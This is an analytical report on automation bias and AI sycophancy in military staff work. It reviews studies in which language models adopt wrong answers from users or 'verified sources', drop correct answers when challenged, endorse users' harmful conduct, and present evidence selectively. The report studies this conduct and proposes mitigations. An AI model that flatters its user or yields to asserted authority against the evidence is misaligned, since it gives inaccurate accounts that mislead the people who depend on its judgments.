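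Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from handing a limited task to a tool such as a calculator. But the 79.8 per cent figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. It leaves out the puzzles on which people did not consult the chatbot, and many people would have fallen for the same tempting answer without help. Accuracy is a better measure. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right, while those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

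These results also allow an estimate of how good a chatbot must be to help on average. If it is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, and people treat its answers as they did in the experiment, it breaks even when:

71.0 × *p* + 31.5 × (1 − *p*) = 45.8

This gives a *p* of about 0.36. A chatbot that was wrong more often than right would still have raised the average score, because people working alone often got these hard puzzles wrong. Experienced staff make fewer mistakes in their own field, so a tool would have to be more accurate to help them. An average also counts all errors equally, while a staff may consider one wrong rendezvous time worse than ten clumsy paragraphs.

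People who used the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those working alone. Their confidence did not reliably fall as they received more wrong answers. This matters in a headquarters because commanders often ask officers how sure they are, and an officer who has read a fluent explanation may sincerely report too much confidence. The ratings suggest that many people did not notice the chatbot's errors, although Defense One described the research as finding that people rely on AI even when they know it is wrong.

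In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Time pressure made them less accurate, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it made them worse at telling the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. Participants followed wrong answers about three-quarters of the time with or without the limit. This gives little support to the common assumption that tired, hurried officers will defer more to a model. Staff might still defer more under pressure if, when they have time, they use slower checks that the short puzzles did not require.

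In the third experiment, participants could earn money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. This reduced the harm from wrong advice but did not eliminate it. Staff seldom get such feedback. A planner may learn months later that a convoy took longer than the plan allowed, and by then will probably not remember whether the time estimate came from a model.

### Planted errors in medical text

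Medicine provides better evidence about trained professionals, because doctors also read long texts, work under time pressure and make decisions that affect other people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to prompt them and evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT.

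Half the doctors received the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in graded the answers, giving credit for the reasoning and proposed tests as well as the diagnosis. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

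Only half the cases contained errors, so if the doctors did equally well on the others, the loss in the cases with errors may have been about 28 points. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the false advice may have been larger. The trial is strong evidence that trained professionals can miss errors in fluent text. But every doctor had the training and access to the model, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none.

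Checking a draft reply to a patient is closer to reviewing a staff paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages. The doctors reviewing them caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors. They caught a similar share of the omissions, which is surprising because an omission leaves nothing on the page to question.

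The explanation may be that a reply to a patient is short. A doctor who reads the patient's question can see that the draft leaves part of it unanswered. It is much harder to notice that a three-page summary omits one condition from a 200-page order. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on the use of AI in legal work, argues that a lawyer can check a cited case against a database but can find a missing one only by redoing the research. That claim is too strong for a lawyer who already knows the field or has a good checklist, but it fits an officer who asked for a summary because he or she had no time to read the original.

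Experience reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These percentages do not transfer to staff papers, because the radiologists were judging images, but they are a reason to doubt that a colonel's experience alone will protect a headquarters from over-reliance.

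### Why people check reliable tools less

A tool that is usually right teaches its users that checking is a waste of time. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and finds 80 per cent of errors, and an error that gets through costs the organisation 20 hours. A check saves time on average if:

chance of an error × 0.8 × 20 hours > 10 minutes

The check is worthwhile for the brigade whenever the chance of an error is above about 1 per cent. But if the author loses only one hour to each error, because another unit has to repair most of the damage, the check saves the author time only when the chance is above about 21 per cent. An officer who sensibly tries to save their own time can therefore check far too little for the brigade's good.

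This also explains how a better tool can let more errors through. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 figures wrong and its users catch 80 per cent of the errors, 20 remain. If a new version gets only 50 wrong but its users check less carefully and catch only 20 per cent, 40 remain. But if the new version gets only 10 wrong, at most 10 errors can remain, even if nobody checks.

Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made more bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. They infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, but the review supports only the narrower conclusion that people are less watchful when a tool performs steadily than when its performance varies. A tool that improved but still made occasional obvious mistakes might keep its users alert.

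According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, bias increases as an answer becomes harder to verify, and non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often. Both problems affect officers who, like the Marine students, use a model for work outside their own speciality.

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) summarises experiments in which over-reliance grew as people kept using an AI that gave them complete recommendations, even when each use was brief and spread over a longer period. Pilots interviewed for the same research did not want to trust such a system blindly, but they also objected to checking every recommendation. Their objection is reasonable, because a tool offers little benefit if its user must redo all the work.

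Explanations help if they make checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some cases, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A model might explain a fuel estimate with three persuasive paragraphs about tempo and terrain, which would be slow to check and might only make the estimate more convincing. If it instead gave the consumption rate and the distance, with the page of the order each came from, a logistics officer could repeat the calculation in a minute.

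### The cost of ignoring good advice

Officers can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Warnings about automation bias would not have helped that crew, and might have made them less willing to believe the system.

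The largest recent military experiment also found more distrust of AI than deference to it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a system that recommends targets. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI system. The difference was greatest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

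This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine recommends. However, preferring a human source is a mistake only if the machine is at least as reliable, and approving a strike is very different from accepting a paragraph in a supply estimate. People have an obvious reason to hesitate when a strike could kill civilians, but an officer may feel no such reason when reading a wrong date in an annex, even though that error can also do serious harm. The detailed information made people readier to accept the machine's recommendations, which would help when the machine was right and do harm when it was wrong.

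Senior American officers also express caution. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army might use in a large war and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, precision, degree of human control, regulation and expected casualties, so that he could estimate how much each one affected the ratings.

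On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. Trust was similar under American and international regulation, at 0.66 and 0.67. Expected civilian deaths had the strongest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 where they were highest.

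Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The survey shows that officers have sensible preferences about AI in general, but not how they would handle a particular answer, since no respondent received advice, checked it or made a decision with it. The doctors in Pakistan had all learned to evaluate a model's output, and planted errors still lowered their scores. An officer who sincerely says "I distrust autonomous systems that lack human oversight" could be misled in the same way while overseeing one.

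The survey also covers a wide range of military technology, although its title refers to strategic decisions. Lushenko thinks attitudes would be similar at different levels of command. That may be true, but an officer could reasonably trust a model to format an annex but not to choose between two plans.

Medicine again shows more clearly what people lose by ignoring good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases, with half of the doctors given access to GPT-4. The doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model on its own scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors who had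 the model evidently failed to use much of what it could offer.

Later results are more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions in medicine, describes a 2025 trial in which doctors did better on patient-care tasks with GPT-4 but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors working with the model did not automatically beat the model alone in either trial. The cases were also complete written descriptions, which suit a language model, whereas information from a patient or within a headquarters is incomplete and someone has to ask for the rest.

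Rejecting good advice can harm a staff's work as much as accepting bad advice. At the Command and General Staff College, an AI agent found a fuel shortage that the supply officers had missed. If they had dismissed the warning because the same agent had underestimated enemy missiles, the shortage would have remained in the plan. A headquarters that measures only how often its officers accept false statements would count dismissing that correct warning as good judgment.

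### What training and practice change

The West Point study did not test training, although its results seem to support it and Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presented them that way. The researchers compared cadets with civilians, but the two groups also differed in their military education, the year they took part and how good they were at identifying aircraft. Once the researchers accounted for which group a person belonged to, knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets' courses may have helped in ways the index missed, or something else may explain the results.

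Horowitz told the publication that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' education was "probably not representative of the average military right now". A fair test would randomly give half of a group of staff officers the training and later ask all of them to review papers with planted errors. The papers should also include correct advice that looks odd, to find out whether the training had improved the officers' judgment or just made them more suspicious.

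The evidence is better for warnings that appear while people work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors who had already received AI training. They assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the scores.

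The doctors with these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they received both kinds of information together, the trial cannot show how much the lights contributed. A headquarters could try the same approach on paragraphs of a draft order. It would work only for errors the other models could detect, and an officer might check a paragraph with a false green light less carefully than one with no light.

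A less resource-intensive method is to ask officers to write down a short answer before they open the model's draft. A logistics officer might spend two minutes estimating that the brigade needs 400,000 gallons, then see that the model's figure is 40,000 and look for the reason. This also works against anchoring, as long as the officer keeps the estimate out of the prompt, because a sycophantic model might agree with it. The method takes time on every task, so it makes most sense for the few numbers and assumptions a plan depends on.

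It also gives officers practice they may otherwise lose. Shaw and Nave cite research reporting that regular reliance on AI in endoscopy, in which doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera, can weaken performance without it. *Trusting the Tool* cites a finding closer to staff work, in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood the material well but learned the least. An officer may therefore brief a mission analysis confidently but be unable to adapt it when the enemy does something unexpected.

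Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who worked on an Air Force Research Laboratory paper about language models, told Defense One that the models tend to impose step-by-step reasoning and may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. This effect would develop over the long term, so hour-long experiments cannot measure it. A headquarters could check for it by having its planners do one exercise a year without AI and grading the results the same way each time.

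## Tests of sycophancy toward a commander's framing

An officer who already favours a plan may describe it to a sycophantic model in words that invite agreement, then treat its agreement as a second opinion. A commander's opinion could have the widest effect, because staff write it into planning guidance, which they then give to the model with their other documents.

### The warnings from Kwik and PLA Daily

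Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, argues that sycophancy would harm armed forces in two ways. In the short term, it would aggravate users' existing biases. If a commander expects the enemy to withdraw, for example, a model that agrees gives him a reason to stop looking for signs of an attack. In the long term, it would lead the whole organisation to trust its tools too much. Headquarters staff will seldom have cause to doubt a model that keeps agreeing with them.

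The Asser Institute (2025), where Kwik works, illustrates the argument with a model that tells an officer an objective is clear of civilians, although a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. This would be sycophancy only if the model had a report about the family and the officer had shown which answer he wanted. Without the report, the model would be out of date, and training it to disagree more often would not help.

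Kwik suggests that developers could train models on exchanges that challenge wrong assumptions, and could penalise them for agreeing with false statements. Armed forces could also teach officers to avoid wording that triggers agreement. Kwik thinks design alone can never remove sycophancy, so headquarters also need procedures that limit the damage when a model agrees anyway.

PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, gave a similar warning in June 2026. Liu, in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that it called sycophancy a "severe threat". The newspaper expected sycophantic models to distort assessments and ignore alternatives, confirming choices commanders had already made and making miscalculation more likely. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), published in an Indian defence journal, likewise argues that AI could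 become a commander's echo chamber.

Kwik's article and the PLA Daily warning make plausible arguments, but neither measures how often a model would agree with a mistaken general. Kwik presents both the short-term and the long-term harm as theory, and Liu's account of the PLA Daily article mentions no test, error count or case.

Human staffs also tell commanders what they want to hear. In Wavell Room's *Bullshit & Botshit*, a Royal Navy medical officer recalls the British inquiry into the Iraq war, which found that nobody had properly challenged judgments presented with unjustified certainty. He argues that people and models need different remedies. A commander can make it safer for a captain to disagree, but a model has no career at risk. Staff officers cannot forget a general's opinion once they have heard it, but they can open a new conversation with the model and leave that opinion out.

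### Questions, statements and "right?"

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion, then comparing the answers. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) identified five main approaches, including invented user biographies and follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" None of the studies it reviewed measured how people perceived the answers. The approaches also define sycophancy differently, so a model's score on one may be a poor predictor of its score on another.

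*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, isolated the effect of wording on sycophancy. It started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and a model turned each question into ten statements making the same claim or its opposite. One question was whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. Some of the matching statements were plain claims that it is, and others began with phrases such as "I believe", "I am convinced" or "the user believes". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times, and two models scored each answer from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and three related traits.

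Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the statements, plain assertions scored lowest, beliefs higher, and convictions slightly higher still. "I believe" also drew more sycophancy than "the user believes".

The direction of this result is clearer than its size. On a 15-point scale, 24 percentage points would be 3.6 points, but at least half of all the scores were 0 or 1, so the researchers may have calculated the gap differently. The questions also had no right answer, so a model that agreed with a user about pasta, for example, did not mislead anyone. The models were less sycophantic about medicine than about hobbies.

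Another 2026 experiment found that a user sounding sure can reduce a model's agreement. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat. The user favoured each option in turn, to cancel out the models' own preferences. On average, models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48 per cent of the time, to "Luna is the better choice, right?" 41 per cent of the time, and to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 68 per cent of the time. A model that consistently preferred one option would say yes half the time, so at 68 per cent the models must often have endorsed both.

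This seems to contradict Dubois and colleagues, but the wording probably explains much of the difference. "Maybe" makes a claim easier to accept, since either name might be better. Newer models also seem less likely to agree with claims that end in a request for confirmation, since "correct?" had much the same effect as "right?". When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher than for the neutral question and rose in 105 of the 106 models.

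The table shows how many percentage points agreement changed when "right?" replaced the neutral question.

| Family | Early model | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo: +4 | GPT-6.1 Sol: −28 |
| Claude | Claude 3 Haiku: +7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5: −39 |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro: +4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: −9 |
| Grok | Grok 4.20: +5 | Grok 4.7: −3 |
| Qwen | Qwen 2.5 72B: +16 | Qwen 3.8 2.4T: −5 |
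| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1: 0 | DeepSeek v4-Pro: +4 |

Many of the early figures are too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-5.4, the model generation that ChatGPT Mil launched with, scored −18. A model that scores low here can still lean toward its user's view when the prompt is different. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less after "right?" but 14 points more after "maybe?". GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less after "right?" but 48 points more when the user had already settled on an option. If developers have trained their models against leading questions like "right?", a test that uses that phrase will make the models look more independent than they are.

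Factual questions make it easier to tell agreement from error. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open models about 42,000 questions, each with one correct answer. They asked each question alone, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one, in 21 wordings. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" It cut average accuracy from 57 to 28 per cent when X was wrong.

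This result may overstate the risk for staff officers, who routinely write "we assess". A user who asks what "we" think has just supplied the answer, and some models may have taken the question literally. When the second sentence asked what "you" think instead, accuracy fell by at most 16 points. Users who said they were "not very sure" had the least influence, the opposite of Parikh's result for "maybe?". A tentative tone may therefore be safer when staff ask questions of fact than when they ask about matters of choice.

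### Does rank matter?

None of these researchers tested how a model responds to someone with a military rank. The closest evidence concerns professors, experts and official-sounding sources, and some of it seems to conflict.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, told seven small open models that the user believed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The models chose that answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. The average overstates how often they abandoned a correct answer, because it includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. When the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, such as a professor, each model's rate changed by no more than 4.4 percentage points.

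Seo and colleagues also found that users' claims of expertise made little difference. Their two "hierarchy" wordings, in which the user either promised to evaluate the answer or claimed always to trust AI, had a similarly small effect, but neither had anything to do with rank.

Outside sources had much larger effects. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that eight models could answer and added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the models, the note reversed 45 to 88 per cent of the correct answers. Most models yielded less often when a user claiming to be an expert gave the same wrong answer. Kumar and Chopra also cite two other 2026 studies in which a wrong answer became more persuasive as its source's expertise or professional standing rose.

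Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and became no more likely to give wrong answers after either kind of note. GenAI.mil users received that model in April 2026, which is reassuring. But GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 were among the seven models that followed the source, so a staff that switches to another model on the same platform may get different behaviour.

It is also reasonable to believe a source that someone has verified. But in a headquarters, an official label can make information seem more thoroughly checked than it is. A commander's signature on an order shows that he approved the plan, but he may not have checked details such as a bridge's measurements.

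Kumar and Chopra then tested whether models process the two kinds of influence separately. They recorded a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, with and without each kind of note, and took the average difference as the pattern for that kind. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points but with wrong users by only 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with users by 42 points and with sources by 11. Two other models gave similar results. Training a model to stop flattering its user may therefore leave it just as ready to accept an error from an official document.

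This would explain much of the conflicting findings on expertise. Wang and colleagues varied what users claimed about themselves, while most of the studies that found an effect attributed the answer to somebody else. A user's opinion alone may also sway the model so much that adding credentials makes little difference.

Some effects of authority could be invisible in a simple count of changed answers. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a claim moves it. They calculate the gap between the model's answer and the suggested one:

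gap = log(probability of the model's answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

The push is how much a claim reduces this gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

Suppose a model must choose between "the route will close" and "the route will hold", and gives the first a probability of 90 per cent, which is log-odds of about 2.2. If a general's opinion that the route will hold lowers the log-odds by 3, the probability of closure falls to 31 per cent and the model's answer changes. If the model had started at 99 per cent, or log-odds of about 4.6, the same shift would have lowered the probability to 83 per cent, and a count of changed answers would have shown no effect.

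Yao and colleagues applied this measure to 13 versions of small open models from five families, from the first stage of training to release. The models had already learned to rank sources in the first stage, so that a professor's endorsement swayed them more than one from a stranger known for being wrong. In ten such comparisons, the early and released versions agreed on the direction 196 times out of 200. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement, so some of what looks like deference is a response to seeing the answer in the prompt.

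Later training added a different weakness. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the early versions mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave them up more often. The effect was stronger if the user named an alternative. When the user wrote "I think the answer is X" before the question, and X was wrong, later versions adopted X on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they could otherwise answer. When the user wrote the same sentence in reply to their answer, they adopted X on 61 to 100 per cent.

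Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, found another reason rank alone may matter less than expected. When five small models followed an invented expert's wrong answer, the expert's assertion contributed more to the result than the expert's biography did. Several experts who agreed persuaded the models more than one did, and in the worst case a model followed them 96 per cent of the time. All five models also deferred more when the claim came after the question than before it. Both conditions are common in staff work, where three section heads may endorse the same estimate and an officer may add the commander's view at the end of a prompt.

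These results suggest that adding "I am a general" to a prompt would have little effect on a model's answers, while adding "the approved intelligence estimate states" could have a large one. This extrapolates from trivia and exam questions, mostly with small models that answered without reasoning first. A model should also defer to a commander on some matters. If the general wants the main attack in the north, a planning tool should accept that priority, but not his word that a northern bridge can carry a tank.

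### Three ways to ask about a supply route

Suppose a division needs to bring in fuel along Route Amber for the next three days. The model has an engineer's report that rain will probably close a bridge on the route tomorrow, so it should answer that the route probably won't stay open that long.

The officer could ask, "Will Route Amber hold for three days?" Dubois and colleagues' results predict the least sycophancy for this wording, but a model can still answer incorrectly if it overlooks the report or misjudges the rain.

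If the officer instead writes, "Route Amber will hold for three days," the same results predict more agreement, and "I am convinced" would probably increase it further. Work by Wang and colleagues and by Seo and colleagues suggests there would be more factual errors too. Adding "right?" might make a recent model more cautious, but Parikh tested that only on personal choices. In all these experiments, the answers were one word, one letter or a few short paragraphs. A model writing a two-page estimate might agree in the first line and mention the bridge in the last, which would be better than leaving it out but could still mislead a busy reader.

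The studies give conflicting predictions about how a model would respond to "The general believes that Route Amber will hold." Dubois and colleagues found that "the user believes" drew more sycophancy than a plain statement but less than "I believe", and Wang and colleagues also found that "they believe" had less effect than "I believe". The general's opinion should therefore have less effect than the officer's own if the model treats him like any other third person, but Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that it could have more if the model treats him like a verified source. In either case, including his opinion would probably draw more agreement than asking the plain question. The studies cannot show whether "general" would have more effect than "lieutenant".

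A commander's framing may be riskiest when it comes after the model has answered correctly. For example, an officer might read that the bridge will probably close and reply, "The general thinks it will hold." Yao and colleagues found that small models were very likely to abandon a correct answer after this kind of reply, although it offers no new evidence. Their conversations stopped after one such reply, and other research they cite found that repeated objections overturn more answers.

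The officer may also know something the model doesn't. If the officer reports that engineers reinforced the bridge this morning, the model should change its answer. A good test would therefore include cases in which the officer is right, and distinguish unsupported opinions from new reports.

The ten fictional crises that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wrote for *MA-Bench* would be a good starting point for these tests. A tester could add one sentence stating a false belief about the route, attribute it to a captain, a general or nobody, and check the resulting briefs against the planners' list of requirements. Official test teams could do the same if their tests do not already cover sycophancy. The sentence should sometimes appear in the prompt and sometimes on page 30 of an annex, because much of a commander's influence reaches the model through documents.

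### What agreement does to the person asking

The best evidence of harm to users comes from personal advice. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a study in *Science* of 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed the user 49 per cent more often than people did on general requests for advice and on 2,000 prompts based on Reddit posts where the forum's readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. When a separate set of prompts described harmful or illegal conduct, the models endorsed it 47 per cent of the time.

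The researchers then had more than 2,400 people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also found its answers more trustworthy and were more willing to use it again. Yet participants rated the two kinds of model as equally objective. The sycophantic answers seldom stated outright that the user was right and often expressed support in neutral, academic language, as a staff paper would.

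These results support both parts of Kwik's argument to some extent. The increased conviction resembles the short-term harm he describes, and the wish to return is a plausible first step towards organisational overtrust. But the participants were individuals talking about their own behaviour. A staff officer defending a fuel estimate usually has colleagues who can object, and has less pride at stake than someone who has quarrelled with a partner.

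Sycophancy also seems less frequent in ordinary use than in some of these tests. Using an automatic classifier, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The rate was 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality. These figures cover one company's model, but they also suggest that the rate depends on the topic, and the rate for logistics could be higher or lower.

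A Princeton experiment shows how an agreeable model can mislead people without making a false statement. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most rules that come to mind are too narrow, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the later sequences.

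When the chatbot ran with its default behaviour, 5.9 per cent of people found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who received random sequences of even numbers. Although the default group's guesses were nearly always wrong, its confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the last. The random group's confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points.

Batista and Griffiths explain this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Consider someone who is choosing between the two rules and sees 8-10-12:

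new odds of "increases by two" = old odds × (chance of seeing 8-10-12 if numbers increase by two ÷ chance of seeing it if any even numbers fit)

Among even numbers up to 20, 8 sequences fit the narrow rule (numbers increasing by two) and 1,000 fit the broad one (any three even numbers). If the chatbot picks at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, the chance of getting 8-10-12 is 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one, so a rational person should multiply the odds of the narrow rule by 125. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fitted the person's guess, the example is equally likely under either rule and is no evidence at all. Someone who does not know how the chatbot chose it will become much too confident in the narrow rule, even if they reason perfectly.

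An officer who expects an attack from the north might ask a model for signs of one. The model could list five accurate reports about the north and leave out seven about the south. A reviewer who checked the list against its sources would find no mistake. The officer should instead ask for the reports that best support each direction of attack, and check how many reports the model had to choose from.

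The experiment is weaker evidence about sycophancy than about selective examples. GPT-5.1 may have continued with 8-10-12 because the sequence is familiar, whatever the participant had guessed. When the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants, 11.8 per cent found the rule, which was no worse than with the default chatbot, so flattery does not seem to have caused the problem. Selective answers can also arise when the user has stated no opinion. In the War College exercise in which the model did not raise Taiwan, the students had expressed no view about the island.

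The task was also abstract and took about five minutes. Participants given random sequences were more likely to drop out before giving a final confidence rating (16.1 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent overall), though this could not explain a gap of more than 60 points. An experienced intelligence officer would know more about the enemy than the participants knew about the hidden rule. The officer might also have a stronger first opinion, which would be harder for contrary evidence to shift.

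### Changing the wording and the model

Rewriting statements as questions is the best-tested remedy that a staff could adopt on its own. Dubois and colleagues estimated how much three methods reduced the odds of a higher sycophancy score. Telling the model not to be sycophantic reduced the odds by about 46 per cent. Telling it to rewrite the user's statement as a question before answering reduced them by about 62 per cent, and having one model rewrite the statement and another answer only the question reduced them by about 81 per cent.

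The last method probably works best because the second model never sees the user's opinion. A headquarters could build it into an agent, but the agent would have to remove opinions but keep facts. For example, it should not turn "I drove over the bridge this morning and it was open" into "Is the bridge open?" The agent should also keep the commander's priorities, which the staff is supposed to follow.

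Kwik's proposal to train officers to avoid certain phrases is harder to carry out. A list that warned against "right?" would steer officers towards "maybe?", which drew more agreement in Parikh's test. The effects also change from one model version to the next. It would be simpler to teach officers to ask plain questions, leave out who believes what, and ask before they reveal their own view.

An officer can also test a claim by stating it both ways in separate conversations, starting one with "Route Amber will hold" and the other with "Route Amber will not hold". If the model agrees with both, neither answer is much use. If it gives the same warning about the bridge each time, the officer knows that the warning doesn't depend on the wording, though it could still be wrong. The test takes a minute and needs no special tool.

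Developers can reduce sycophancy in training. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that some of Google's models would agree with a plainly wrong sum if the user did, even when the models could tell it was wrong. Additional training on artificial examples stopped the models from following such mistakes. The training worked best when the researchers left out examples whose claims the model could not judge for itself. This matters for staff work because a model often cannot independently judge a claim about a unit's fuel or a local bridge.

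Researchers have also reduced deference by changing a model's internal activations while it runs. Nguyen and colleagues cut agreement with wrong authorities from 96 to 25 per cent in their strongest case. Kumar and Chopra reduced agreement with wrong sources in four of five models. They detected no loss of accuracy on two general tests, but used only 300 and 200 questions. Staff who use a commercial model through GenAI.mil cannot make such changes themselves, so they would depend on the supplier to make them.

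A less sycophantic model is not always more accurate. Seo and colleagues found that larger models resisted wrong opinions better but were no better at correcting their own mistakes. Yao and colleagues point out that a model that holds firmly to its answers also keeps its wrong ones. A headquarters choosing between models should therefore count how often each model drops a correct warning because the general disagrees, and how often it keeps a wrong warning after a lieutenant corrects it with the engineers' latest report.

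## How errors pass through staff papers

A model's mistake does little harm until someone copies it into a paper. Suppose an engineer reports that a bridge will carry fuel trucks "if the river stays below two metres". A logistics officer asks a model for a summary and gets "the bridge will carry fuel trucks". The officer pastes that sentence into the running estimate and lists the engineer's report as the source. The next day, a captain drafts the logistics annex from the estimate and writes that engineers have confirmed the bridge will carry fuel trucks.

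The annex then goes to reviewers. The operations officer sees that the logistics section has approved it and reads only the paragraphs on timing. The chief of staff sees two approvals and reads even less. Finally, someone asks the model that wrote the summary to check the annex against the running estimate, and the model correctly finds that the two agree.

Nobody in this example was especially careless. A staff would never finish an order if every reader checked every source, and an approval is a reasonable sign that somebody has checked. But later readers seldom know what earlier ones checked. Only the first officer had both the summary and the engineer's report, and automation bias made him less likely to compare them.

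Using the same model to draft and check can also let omissions through. If the model gets only the estimate, it cannot find a condition that the estimate lacks. If it also gets the engineer's report, it has a fair chance of noticing the river level, but it may miss it again for the same reason as before. In the staff college's chain of agents, the agent that made the slides never received the original order.

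### False facts, lost qualifications and omissions

A false factual claim, such as a mention of a bridge that does not exist, is often the easiest error to check because a reader can look at a map without knowing where the writer got the claim.

A lost qualification is harder to find. The bridge exists and can carry trucks, so a map or a quick call to an engineer might seem to confirm the sentence. The reader has to find the original passage and compare it with the sentence to discover the missing condition.

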